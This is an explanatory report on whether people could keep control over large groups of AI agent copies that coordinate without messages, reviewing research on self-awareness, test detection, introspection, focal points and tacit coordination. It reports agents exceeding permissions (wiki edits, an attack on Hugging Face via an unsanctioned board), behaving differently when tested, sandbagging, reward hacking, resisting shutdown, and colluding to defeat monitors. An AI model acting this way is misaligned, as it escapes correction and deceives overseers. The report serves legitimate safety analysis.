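# Human control over coalitions of self-aware AI agents that coordinate without communication

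## What the question means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and taking actions. After each step, it looks at the result and plans the next. One organisation can run thousands of agents at once. In a large software company, some might fix faults in the code, some might answer customers or search contracts for errors, and others might check the rest of the agents' work. Most of them may run on the same two or three models, because training a leading model is expensive and running another copy of it is cheap.

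The company's staff expect to be able to see what the agents do, correct them and switch them off. The question is whether the staff could still do this if many of the agents began to act together for a goal the staff would reject, without sending one another messages that anyone could read or block. In the nearest real event, the agents did exchange messages. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate computing environments used an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

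A model is a trained neural network, and its weights are the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and working memory. Instances that run on the same weights are copies of one another, even if one writes code and another answers the phone. In this report, a coalition is a group of agents whose actions serve a common aim, whether or not they agreed on it.

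A group of AI agents can count as a coalition without an agreement, although human coalitions usually begin with one. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) attribute a goal to a group when doing so helps to predict what the group will do. It makes little sense to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony predicts its behaviour very well. The same test works for AI agents, whether or not any one of them ever made a plan.

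### Why large groups of agents are likely

The main reason is that operators can copy agents. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that an operator can copy an AI system's memory as well as its code, without loss. Once one agent has learned a job, the operator can make a thousand copies that already know how to do it.

The other reason is that running AI is getting cheaper. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, and better algorithms add a factor of roughly three, so the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. On that trend, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. If spending on hardware also keeps growing at its recent rate, the total effective supply of computing grows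 about tenfold a year, or 10¹⁰ over a decade. For every instance that can run now, more instances could then run than there are people on Earth. These are extrapolations, and Genewein and colleagues note that they could fail if more advanced models each need much more computing power, which would leave room for fewer of them.

They also expect large groups to act as units sometimes. For instance, a fully automated corporation might have different aims from the agents inside it. It is less clear how much near-identical copies gain by working together, since human groups get part of their strength from differences between their members.

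Current practice is more limited. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) asked companies how they used agents in mid-2026. Many ran several agents, but few had deliberately connected them. The main exception was coding products that start worker agents for parts of a job. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) describe deployments with hundreds or thousands of copies of one model, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Since many agents run side by side and few have intended links, if they acted jointly, it would often be in a way that nobody had designed.

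The agents in the scenario all work for one organisation. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, meaning that a single body sets every agent's objectives and permissions and controls the systems they run on. No company has that much control over its suppliers' agents or strangers' agents on the open internet, so the scenario gives the overseers the best position they are likely to have.

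### Four kinds of shared knowledge

People often say that such agents "share knowledge". The phrase can mean four things, which do quite different work.

Calling two AI agents similar can mean that they share training data. Two models from rival companies may have learned from much the same books and websites, and so have the same facts and conventions available, but they can still respond differently to the same situation.

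Agents that coordinate without communication may have the same weights. Copies share dispositions as well as facts, so they tend to respond alike in similar situations. Reid and colleagues list this among their risk factors as model monoculture, because copies also have the same blind spots and make the same errors. But weights are fixed before the agents start work, so a copy can't learn from them what another copy is currently doing, or even whether another copy is running.

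Agents can pass news to each other through a shared store of files or memory. If one agent records in a shared folder that a test has failed, every agent with access can learn it. The operator can also inspect, restrict or remove the store, which is much harder to do with a disposition spread through billions of weights.

The fourth meaning is common knowledge, a technical term from philosophy and game theory. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose the instructions given to each of a thousand copies mention that it is one of a thousand. Every copy then knows the fact, but none can tell whether the others were told. If the instructions add that every copy has received this same text, each can work out that the others know, and that the others can work out the same about it. The difference matters most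 when an action succeeds only if many agents take part and fails badly for an agent that tries it alone. Such an agent needs grounds to expect the others to act, and their willingness depends on what they expect of it. Identical weights may help it guess what the others will do, but they do not by themselves create common knowledge.

### What counts as communication

"Without communication" is just as ambiguous. The clearest case of communication is a message, meaning text that one agent sends to another through a channel that the operator provided or the agents found. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking text, which is called steganography, is still communication.

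Agents can also coordinate less directly, through traces, as when one edits a document or moves a calendar entry and another later finds the change and reacts to it. Biologists call this stigmergy. Reid and colleagues use the term for agents linked through a shared environment, and they note that office agents working for different employees can already interact this way through common documents, calendars and code.

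In the most extreme case, the running agents exchange nothing. Each chooses alone, and the choices match because the same weights produced them or because one option stands out to all (a focal point). *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "tacit coordination" only for cases like this, in which each party chooses independently and without binding commitments. Reid and colleagues use "tacit collusion" for agents that converge by watching one another's actions. For convenience, this report uses "tacit coordination" more broadly to mean making choices that fit together without exchanging messages, whether or not the agents can see what the others have done.

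Agents that coordinate without communicating still depend on shared information. Hammond and colleagues observe that two decisions cannot become correlated unless information has reached both, but that it may come from a common cause instead of a conversation. For copies of a model, the common cause is their training. A company can cut every connection between its agents without removing this source of agreement, because training has already shaped each of them.

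Real cases often lie in between. In May and June 2026, agents made about 17,000 edits to DSEwiki, part of a public German wiki, although they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. They mostly passed on information that helped with their tasks. Tan and colleagues built a small version of this situation. Copies of a model take a quiz, each with only some of the answers, and the rules forbid sharing. They can all write to a wiki that has no search function or list of pages, so one copy can find another's note only by typing the exact title of the page. A copy's first choice of title depends only on its prompt and weights. Once it opens a page that others have written on, it has seen what they did, which changes how some models behave in large groups. The game starts with no communication and moves to coordination by traces within a few rounds.

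### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' objectives match.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective and still fail to act together. In one experiment, two language models had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

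Conflict, in a broad sense, covers cases where agents with different but overlapping objectives end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. One example comes from simulations in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

Agents collude when they cooperate against people's wishes. The textbook case is a group of firms that keep prices high at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues extend the idea to agents that have no competing interests but are "jointly misaligned", meaning that they work together towards a goal their principals (the people or organisations they act for) did not choose. A coalition of agents acting against its overseers is collusion in this extended sense.

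The usual ways to prevent miscoordination and conflict are to help agents communicate, predict one another and build trust, all of which also make collusion easier. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems improve, whereas collusion may get worse. Collusion also threatens safety methods that use one AI system to check another, since these rely on the two not cooperating. When Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025, they knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had shown a collective agency that posed an obvious risk, and they called their discussion of it speculative. The wiki edits and the Hugging Face attack came more than a year later.

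### What it means to have control, and to lose it

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize writers on the loss of control for seldom explaining what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which has four requirements. Those in control must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. Finally, the parts of the system they use must have compatible enough goals. Thirty reviewers overseeing five thousand fast agents may have a working loop but lack requisite variety.

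On this account, control comes in degrees and is always held by a particular person or group. A company's security team may have some control over its agents while the company's customers have none. People can also lose control through enough disruption, even if no AI system gains it. Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI system as setting goals if it behaves that way, without deciding whether it is conscious.

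A narrower definition is more useful for groups of agents. Control is the continuing ability of people to direct, limit and stop agents, whatever the agents aim at. One means of control is oversight, in which people, or tools acting for them, observe what agents do and can correct it. Control differs from alignment, which is the match between a system's objectives and those its developers intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that strong enough safety measures might also control a system that is not aligned. So finding that a thousand agents share a bad aim would not settle whether people had lost control of them.

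Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) defines it more strictly: the system must operate outside effective human or automated control, and regaining control must be highly difficult or impossible. A coalition that engineers found and shut down within hours would meet the first definition but not the second. Uuk and colleagues also describe a scale from earlier work that covers both kinds of case. Its three levels are deviation, where the harm is small and easy to interrupt; bounded loss of control, where the harm is severe but can still be interrupted; and strict loss of control, where the harm is severe and very hard to interrupt.

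Loss of control can be active, where AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, or passive, where people hand over decisions until they can no longer follow them well enough to step in. A coalition is an example of active loss of control, although a company that had already lost control passively would be slower to notice one.

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to active loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation, and judged the overall case "weakly plausible". This judgment rates the quality of the evidence and does not estimate a probability. It is based on models released up to mid-2025, which they considered one generation behind the frontier. They also assessed each property separately and did not model how the properties would combine, which is most of the problem for a coalition.

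### The four conditions

For people to lose control in the way the scenario describes, four things must hold together:

1. The agents know that they are among many like themselves.
2. Their choices match.
3. They have a common aim that their overseers would reject.
4. Oversight misses what they are doing, or sees it and cannot stop it.

"Know" in the first condition refers to functional self-awareness, which is an agent's usable knowledge of its own nature, situation and dispositions, whether or not it has inner experience.

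The question arises only when the agents' choices match, those choices serve an objectionable aim, and oversight fails. If the choices do not match, the organisation can deal with each misbehaving agent separately. If they match but serve no objectionable aim, they are usually welcome, as when every agent formats its code in the same way. If oversight works, people notice the incident and end it.

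The need for self-knowledge is easier to doubt than the need for the other conditions. The players in Tan and colleagues' quiz game were not told that the others were copies of the same model, yet copies still found one another's pages. Agents can evidently coordinate in a small way without being told what the other agents are. A larger and riskier joint action may be different, because an agent would need some reason to count on the others.

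The four conditions are also not independent. The same weights that make the copies' choices match could also give every copy the same unwanted aim, and if the monitor (the person, program or model that checks the agents) is itself a copy, it may share that aim. A single flaw in training could therefore bring about several of the conditions at once, so multiplying separate estimates may understate the danger. For example, if each condition had an even chance of holding, multiplying would give a one in sixteen chance that all four hold, which could be too low. The sections below examine the conditions in turn, beginning with what agents gain from knowing what they are.

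## What self-awareness adds to a group of agents

The first condition requires only functional self-awareness, which leaves open whether an agent has any inner experience. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, also sets that question aside because no existing test can settle it.

The control problem does not depend on whether the agents are conscious. Suppose an agent works out that its copies will all leave a certain fault unreported, and therefore leaves it unreported too. Its overseers have the same problem whether or not the agent experienced anything while reasoning. Evidence that the agent was conscious might change what people owe it, but would not help a security team predict what it will do next.

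Functional self-awareness includes several abilities, and a model can be good at one and very bad at another. An agent may know that it is an AI model and where it is running, recognise when it is being tested, report its own dispositions or internal states, recognise its own output, and know that copies of it are running.

### Knowing what one is, and recognising a test

Models get basic facts about themselves from training or from their instructions. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models about one another, and most of the models could identify the major model families, including their own. This knowledge can be out of date. When GPT-5 had to choose from a list that included its own name, it reasoned that OpenAI had not released GPT-5 yet.

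It makes no difference to a coalition that its members' knowledge of themselves is second-hand. An agent that knows it is a model run by a company can draw on everything it has read about how companies monitor, retrain and replace models. Other agents with the same training can draw the same conclusions.

Recognising a test takes more skill. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. Each model had to classify each record as one or the other. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

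These numbers depend on the method. Every judge rated text by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like ordinary use, and which model wrote a record explained about 11% of the variation in scores on ordinary-use records. The researchers also chose the questions that best brought out each model's ability, so their results show what models can do when asked, not how often a working agent considers whether it is in ordinary use without being prompted.

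Copies of a model that can tell tests from real work could all behave well in tests and differently afterwards without agreeing to do so, since each would make the same judgement from the same cues. But when models ranked pairs of a test and a real task by which was more likely to be the test, even the best model got about one pair in nine wrong. If the overseers ran enough varied tests, some copy would probably mistake one for real work and reveal how the others would behave outside tests.

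### Reporting internal states and dispositions

A model that talks about its inner workings may be repeating what it has read. To test for this, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, planted concepts in models' internal activity in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity associated with a word such as "bread", added it to the network during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed it, and also named the concept.

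Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. In a typical failure, the model noticed nothing. In one trial where the injected word was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no explanation of the set-up, 2 of 50 answers looked like introspection.

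Models may have more of this ability than they show. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability, in openly available models, to the later stage of training in which a model learns to prefer some answers over others. Disabling one model's learned tendency to refuse raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but the model then gave false alarms in 7.3% of trials.

It is hard to see how a coalition could use this ability at present, because noticing the concept "bread" in its own processing does not help an agent predict what others will do. If the ability became reliable, it might let agents notice when overseers were altering their internal activity to test or restrain them.

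Knowing its own dispositions would be more useful to an agent, because its copies share them. The evidence on whether models have this knowledge is mixed. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) recounts work by Betley and colleagues, also from 2025, showing that models trained into a habit could describe it without being trained to do so. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models harmful in many unrelated ways, and then retrained them on correct material. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness followed measured harmfulness fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match in order).

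The models' ratings of their own harmfulness were least accurate where an overseer would most want to rely on them. After the retraining, the trivia models rated themselves at 0.14 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but their measured harmfulness was still 0.43.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how 12 models behaved across the situations in nine evaluations, such as how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure in each of many school subjects. It then asked each model to predict its own rates. The predictions were close to useless, as their correlation with actual behaviour was 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the model saw the exact test questions. But the model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour as well (0.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better predictor (0.35).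 A model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour.

The two results are compatible. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed greatly in overall harmfulness, and a model can apparently detect a change that large. Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a model would misbehave, and there the models had a theory of how AI assistants behave but hardly any self-knowledge.

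Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged access to themselves. By the standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model introspects only if it judges its own state better than another model could with the same information. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such advantage. After two small models were trained on records of how one of them behaved, the other predicted that behaviour equally well. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own answer helped to predict its later behaviour more than another model's explanation did, even when the other model was stronger. The results may differ because explaining a decision just made is easier than forecasting a rate over many situations. The dispute matters less for a coalition than it seems to, since a general theory of AI assistants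 would also help an agent to predict its copies and models from other companies.

### Recognising one's own output

Agents that leave notes in shared files would benefit from recognizing which notes were written by copies of themselves. Early studies suggested that they could. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) lists several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models picked out their own summaries or continuations.

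Bai and colleagues found no such skill in newer models. They collected 1,000 short texts and 1,000 longer ones, split equally among ten models, and asked each model which one had written each text. The models named the right author 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They attributed 97.7% of the longer texts to the GPT and Claude families, which had written 40% of them, apparently because they associated good writing with famous names. On the simpler question "did you write this?", the average model scored below the 90% it would have gotten by always answering no.

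*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports, however, that a model's predictions of the next word are less spread out when it reads its own writing than when it reads another model's. This held even when researchers told all the models to write as pirates. So a model can process its own text differently and still be unable to say whose it is. An agent looking for allies would therefore do better to rely on an agreed place or label than on style. The copies in Tan and colleagues' quiz game found one another by typing the same page titles, which didn't require them to recognize who wrote what.

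### Knowing about copies, and predicting them

An agent usually learns about its copies from its instructions, which can be false. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) describes a game in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Researchers told some models that they were playing against another AI agent and others that they were playing against themselves, which was sometimes a lie. Being told they were playing against themselves changed how much the models paid in. Agents can also be wrong about who resembles them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tended to judge another model's written reasoning as very similar to their own.

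An agent that believes copies of itself are running can predict their behavior by self-simulation. It assumes a copy faces the same problem, so it works through the problem and uses its own answer as the forecast. It then chooses its action expecting the copy to do the same. The copy can predict the agent in the same way, without any message passing between them.

The poor self-predictions that Blandfort and Pawar measured do not rule this out. Those models were describing themselves, whereas an agent that works through a copy's problem uses its dispositions without having to describe them. Blandfort and Pawar similarly suggest that what a model will do with one prompt is present in its processing of that prompt, but that how often it does something across many contexts is not represented in any one place.

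In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 models play games when told only that the other players run on the same model. The models played each game once, without exchanging messages. A score of 0 meant doing as well as the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, a standard benchmark in which players choose independently and none can gain by changing strategy alone. A score of 1 meant the best joint result. With two players, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven kinds of game. Most of the smaller open models made partial gains when the players needed to choose the same action.

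When the players needed to choose different actions, several of the open models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Self-simulation causes this because the copies reason the same way. If an agent expects its copy to take the left-hand task and so takes the right-hand one, its copy does the same, and both end up on the right-hand task. To divide up work, copies need something that distinguishes them, such as a different number in each one's instructions.

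Larger groups did worse. In games between two teams of two or three agents, most models fell below the benchmark once each agent had three actions to choose from. The exception was games that paid off only if enough members of each team took part. In those games, every model beat the benchmark with two actions and scored near or above it with three. Sinishaw and colleagues did not run the two leading models in teams because of the cost. They also compared the models with a calculated equilibrium rather than with players who had not been told about their copies, so the scores do not measure how much the knowledge itself contributed.

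### Where the prediction fails

Two agents that share weights can still differ. According to Kundu and colleagues, an exact copy would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Working agents rarely meet that standard for long. One may have spent six hours on a billing fault, while another may have just received a security warning or may lack a tool the first one has. An agent that asks "what would I do?" to predict its copy is then reasoning from the wrong situation. It could imagine the copy's situation instead, but it would have to guess what the copy has seen.

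Chance is a further obstacle to coordination, mainly for plans that need every copy to join. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model with the same prompt can reach different decisions. Suppose each copy joins some action with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that 20 copies all join is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and for 100 copies it is below 1%. But if the action needs only 900 out of 1,000 copies, it is almost certain to get them, because the number that join will nearly always be within 25 of 950.

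The agent does not know that the figure is 0.95, either, and its own decision gives it only one sample. If it began by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, one decision to join would raise its estimate that the next copy would join to only two in three. Working through the problem ten times and deciding to join each time would raise the estimate to eleven in twelve, but that takes effort and may leave a written record that a monitor could read.

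Errors in an agent's self-model could consistently skew its predictions in one direction. Blandfort and Pawar found that models understate their own harmful behaviour by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with their answers about AI agents in general. An agent that relied on such a self-description would expect its copies to refuse more often than they do. That would discourage it from starting anything risky that depended on them, so this error helps the overseers. The advantage may not last, since an agent could ask about AI agents in general instead.

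A mistaken belief can also be self-fulfilling. If a thousand agents wrongly think they are copies, each may act on the expectation that the rest will do the same, and their actions will match. Kundu and colleagues cite a consistent finding by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) that cooperation depended more on whether a model expected the other player to reason as it did than on whether the two were the same model. Whether an accurate prediction gives an agent any reason to cooperate is a separate question.

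### What counts as one agent

This report has so far counted each running instance as an agent, but there are other ways to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and ends up breaking the law. It is unclear whether one agent or eighteen were involved. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which links an action to the person answerable for it, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting unit with coherent goals of its own. Thick identity is much harder to establish, because copies may share goals or compete, and we cannot tell which from the hardware or the weights. The argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

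In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On that view, a thousand copies with separate conversations are a thousand agents that form a coalition. If agents are instead distinguished by their goals, a coalition whose members wanted the same thing might be a single agent in many places.

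Whether a model regards its copies as itself may affect what it does. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained separate versions of five openly available models to identify with their weights, running instance, model family, goal or preferences. The training texts said only what "I" refers to and when it ends, and expressed no wishes. Before this training, the models called an identical deployment "me" in fewer than 1% of answers. Afterwards, the versions that identified with their weights, goal or preferences did so in 70% to 83% of answers.

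Their choices changed too. Versions that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown 74% of the time if an identical deployment would take over, and 18% of the time if the replacement was an unrelated model. The original models did so 47% and 58% of the time, respectively. The same versions objected more often than the originals to deleting every copy of their weights, by 45 percentage points. Versions that identified with the running instance rejected nearly every shutdown, whatever the replacement.

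Agents that identified with their weights might therefore be easy to stop one at a time but harder to retrain or shut down together. They would also have less to lose from a joint action that ended some of them. This is still speculation, because Hao and Ho's models chose between options in imagined situations and had no tools to act with. The under-1% figure is a better guide to models without such training, which treat a copy as a separate agent but could still predict what it would do.

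How overseers should count agents depends on what they are trying to do. To stop a coalition, they have to reach every instance. To correct a disposition, they may need to change only one set of weights. To detect a coalition, they have to look for a shared aim, which may be common to several models or to only some copies of one model.

### How self-knowledge can help overseers

Whatever makes copies predictable to one another also makes them predictable to people. If a model can honestly report a bad disposition, one report applies to every copy. But a model with something to hide may not be honest, and Blandfort and Pawar advise against being reassured by a model's promise that it would not misbehave.

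In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this by training models to report their habits honestly. They gave known habits to hundreds of versions of a model, then trained a small add-on to the weights that made each version state its habit when asked. They tested the add-on on 56 other versions, each with a hidden bad behaviour that it had been trained not to admit. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the add-on and 53% with the next best tool.

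The add-on also raised false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from two models that had been built to underperform, but also in about 16% of answers from models that had not. It drew out 16 of 52 specific habits from a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system, but never the aim behind them. Overseers searching for a coalition would most need to find its common aim.

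Overseers can also give the model the same prompt a thousand times and count how often it makes each choice, whereas a single copy has only its own decision as evidence. They would need to use the agents' real prompts and working histories, because imitations can give different results. When Blandfort and Pawar measured models on imitation scenarios, the results correlated at only 0.14 with behaviour in the original evaluations. Even with real prompts, a model that can tell an evaluation from ordinary work might behave differently in these tests.

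## How agents can make matching choices without exchanging messages

The second condition for a coalition is that the agents' choices match. Agents that exchange no messages can still make matching choices in three ways. One option may stand out to all of them, they may run the same decision procedure, or they may all observe the same event and react to it.

The economist Thomas Schelling described the first way in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station is no better for meeting than many other places, except that each person expects the other to think of it. Such an option is called a focal point, and the quality that makes it stand out is called salience.

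Copies of a model can match with less thought, and even without trying to, because the same weights tend to give the same answer to the same question. By contrast, an agent looks for a focal point only if it has a reason to match.

A public signal, such as a date, an outage notice or a new software release, reaches every agent without any agent sending it. It can help with timing, because agents on separate tasks would otherwise reach the same decision at different moments. But it works only if the agents already connect it with the same action. Drivers who have never met take turns at a traffic light because they have all learned what red means. Agents that all notice it is the first of the month still need salience or shared weights to choose the same action.

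### Why equilibrium theory does not settle the choice

Suppose two agents earn a reward only if they name the same whole number from 1 to 100. If both name 37, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of every other number, so 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers are equilibria. All 100 are equally good, and the theory gives no reason to expect one over another.

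*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to the standard assumption that the names of the options make no difference to the players. A player who ignores the names cannot tell the options apart, and can only choose at random with equal chances. With 100 options, two such players match on average once in 100 tries. No player can guarantee a better rate against every possible partner. People do much better because they use the names. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* points out that they often choose 1, 50 or 100.

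If the two agents must name different numbers, choosing at random succeeds 99 times in 100. In theory, then, making different choices should be much easier than making matching ones, but in experiments language models are better at matching.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure is the coordination index, the probability that two agents drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If n agents choose and m of them pick a given option, the index is the sum of m(m − 1) over all options, divided by n(n − 1).

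For example, if ten agents choose among five options and split 6, 3 and 1, the sum is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36. Dividing by 10 × 9 = 90 gives an index of 0.40. Researchers often multiply the index by the number of options to compare questions with different numbers of answers. This normalised index is 0.40 × 5 = 2.0. Random choice would give 1 on average and full agreement would give 5, so these agents agree twice as often as chance predicts.

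### How well language models match

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* applied this measure to more than 20 models. The questions came from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 multiple-choice questions for each city. Depending on the instruction, people and models simply picked an option, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to pick the same option as the partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

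The models agreed much more than people did when simply picking an answer. On the Amsterdam questions, people had a normalised index of 1.12, compared with 1.77 for the Qwen models and 2.02 for the Llama models. Being asked to coordinate helped people more, raising their index to 1.85, compared with 1.92 for Qwen and 2.24 for Llama. The Nottingham results are harder to interpret. The paper describes people as clearly ahead, but its breakdown by model family puts them at 2.18, between Qwen at 2.14 and Llama at 2.50. Models from one family agreed more than a mixture of families did because their answers were less varied.

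The models did worst where the obvious answer depended on culture. Asked to choose between Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the prompt told the models to choose as someone from Nottingham would, their index on this question rose to 4.74 out of 5. Asked to choose between the year 2000 and four years around 1980, most people chose 2000, but many models chose 1979, the only prime number on the list.

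More reasoning did not clearly improve agreement. The researchers ran OpenAI's two open models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and high effort sometimes lowered agreement. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on a randomly ordered list. With the Nottingham prompt, it sometimes started with the year 2000 but switched to 1978, when the local football club won the league.

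Two further tests used a bargaining game and a map task instead of quiz questions. In the game, two players each decide who should get each disc on a board, and both lose points on any disc they disagree about. GPT-oss-120B and a human partner together scored about 61 over ten games, compared with 51 for two people. In the map task, models predicted where searchers had found 65 missing hikers. Advice to look for places that stand out helped only when the hiker had ended up near a landmark, where it reduced the average error of about 2.5 kilometres by 170 metres.

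When the task was to coordinate, combining the answers of people and GPT-oss-120B produced a lower index than people's answers alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. An overseer's intuition about where agents would converge may therefore be wrong.

Ballestero and colleagues separated matching on purpose from matching by accident. They gave 12 open questions, such as "name a city", to 301 people and 16 models. Each model answered each question 50 times under each instruction. They measured how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

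| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the other's answer | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the other's answer | 4% | 27% |

Copies agreed 58% of the time even when they had no reason to, so most of their success at matching on this simple choice came from having the same weights. The models also changed their answers when they were asked to match. Only 5.8% of answers were 1 when the task was to name any positive number, compared with 78.8% when the task was to match. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on how often it matched.

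Two different models agreed 36% of the time when each could give any answer, which is still more than two people who were trying to match. An informal experiment, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, had a similar result for models that were trying to match. Five models from five companies answered 75 short prompts and earned a point for each other model that gave the same answer. They averaged between 1.64 and 1.84 points per prompt out of a possible 4, so two models agreed about 43% of the time. All five answered "7" when asked for a number from 1 to 10 and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. They did not all agree on an island, and when the prompt was "an AI model", Grok 4 named itself. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the overall rate is more informative than the ranking of the models.

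### Where matching breaks down

In other experiments from 2026, the same kinds of model appeared to coordinate poorly. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used nine small games, each built around one difficulty, to test agents that had to work together the first time they met, with nothing agreed in advance.

In one game, the first player sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and the second player has to name it. The pair gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal, which guarantees a net gain of 5, or can switch a light on or off without losing any points. The light helps only if both players give it the same meaning. Strangers have no reason to choose "on means cat" over "on means dog", so they do best to remove the wall.

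Most of the models used the light. In one round, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the light's meaning was arbitrary, then chose "on means cat", partly to avoid paying. Its partner, GPT-5.2, treated "on means dog" as the natural reading and guessed wrong. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games.

Telling the agents that they were playing an identical copy made them worse at this game. GPT-5.2 paid to remove the wall about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it. The rest of the time, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its partner no information. It acted as if its copy would understand a convention that it did not follow consistently. Gemini 3 Pro followed a consistent convention, so it coordinated well with itself.

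More capable models did not reliably do better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe policy that larger ones missed. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pay for the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol paid far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

Agents can also fail to match when two options stand out for different reasons. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs to play a game in which one lever paid slightly more and another had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid more, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either choice is sensible, but two agents that split between them earn nothing.

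When the prompt gave all agents a short instruction to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2 in five. The developers had in effect arranged some of the coordination in advance. A company could do this unintentionally by giving all its agents the same standing instructions.

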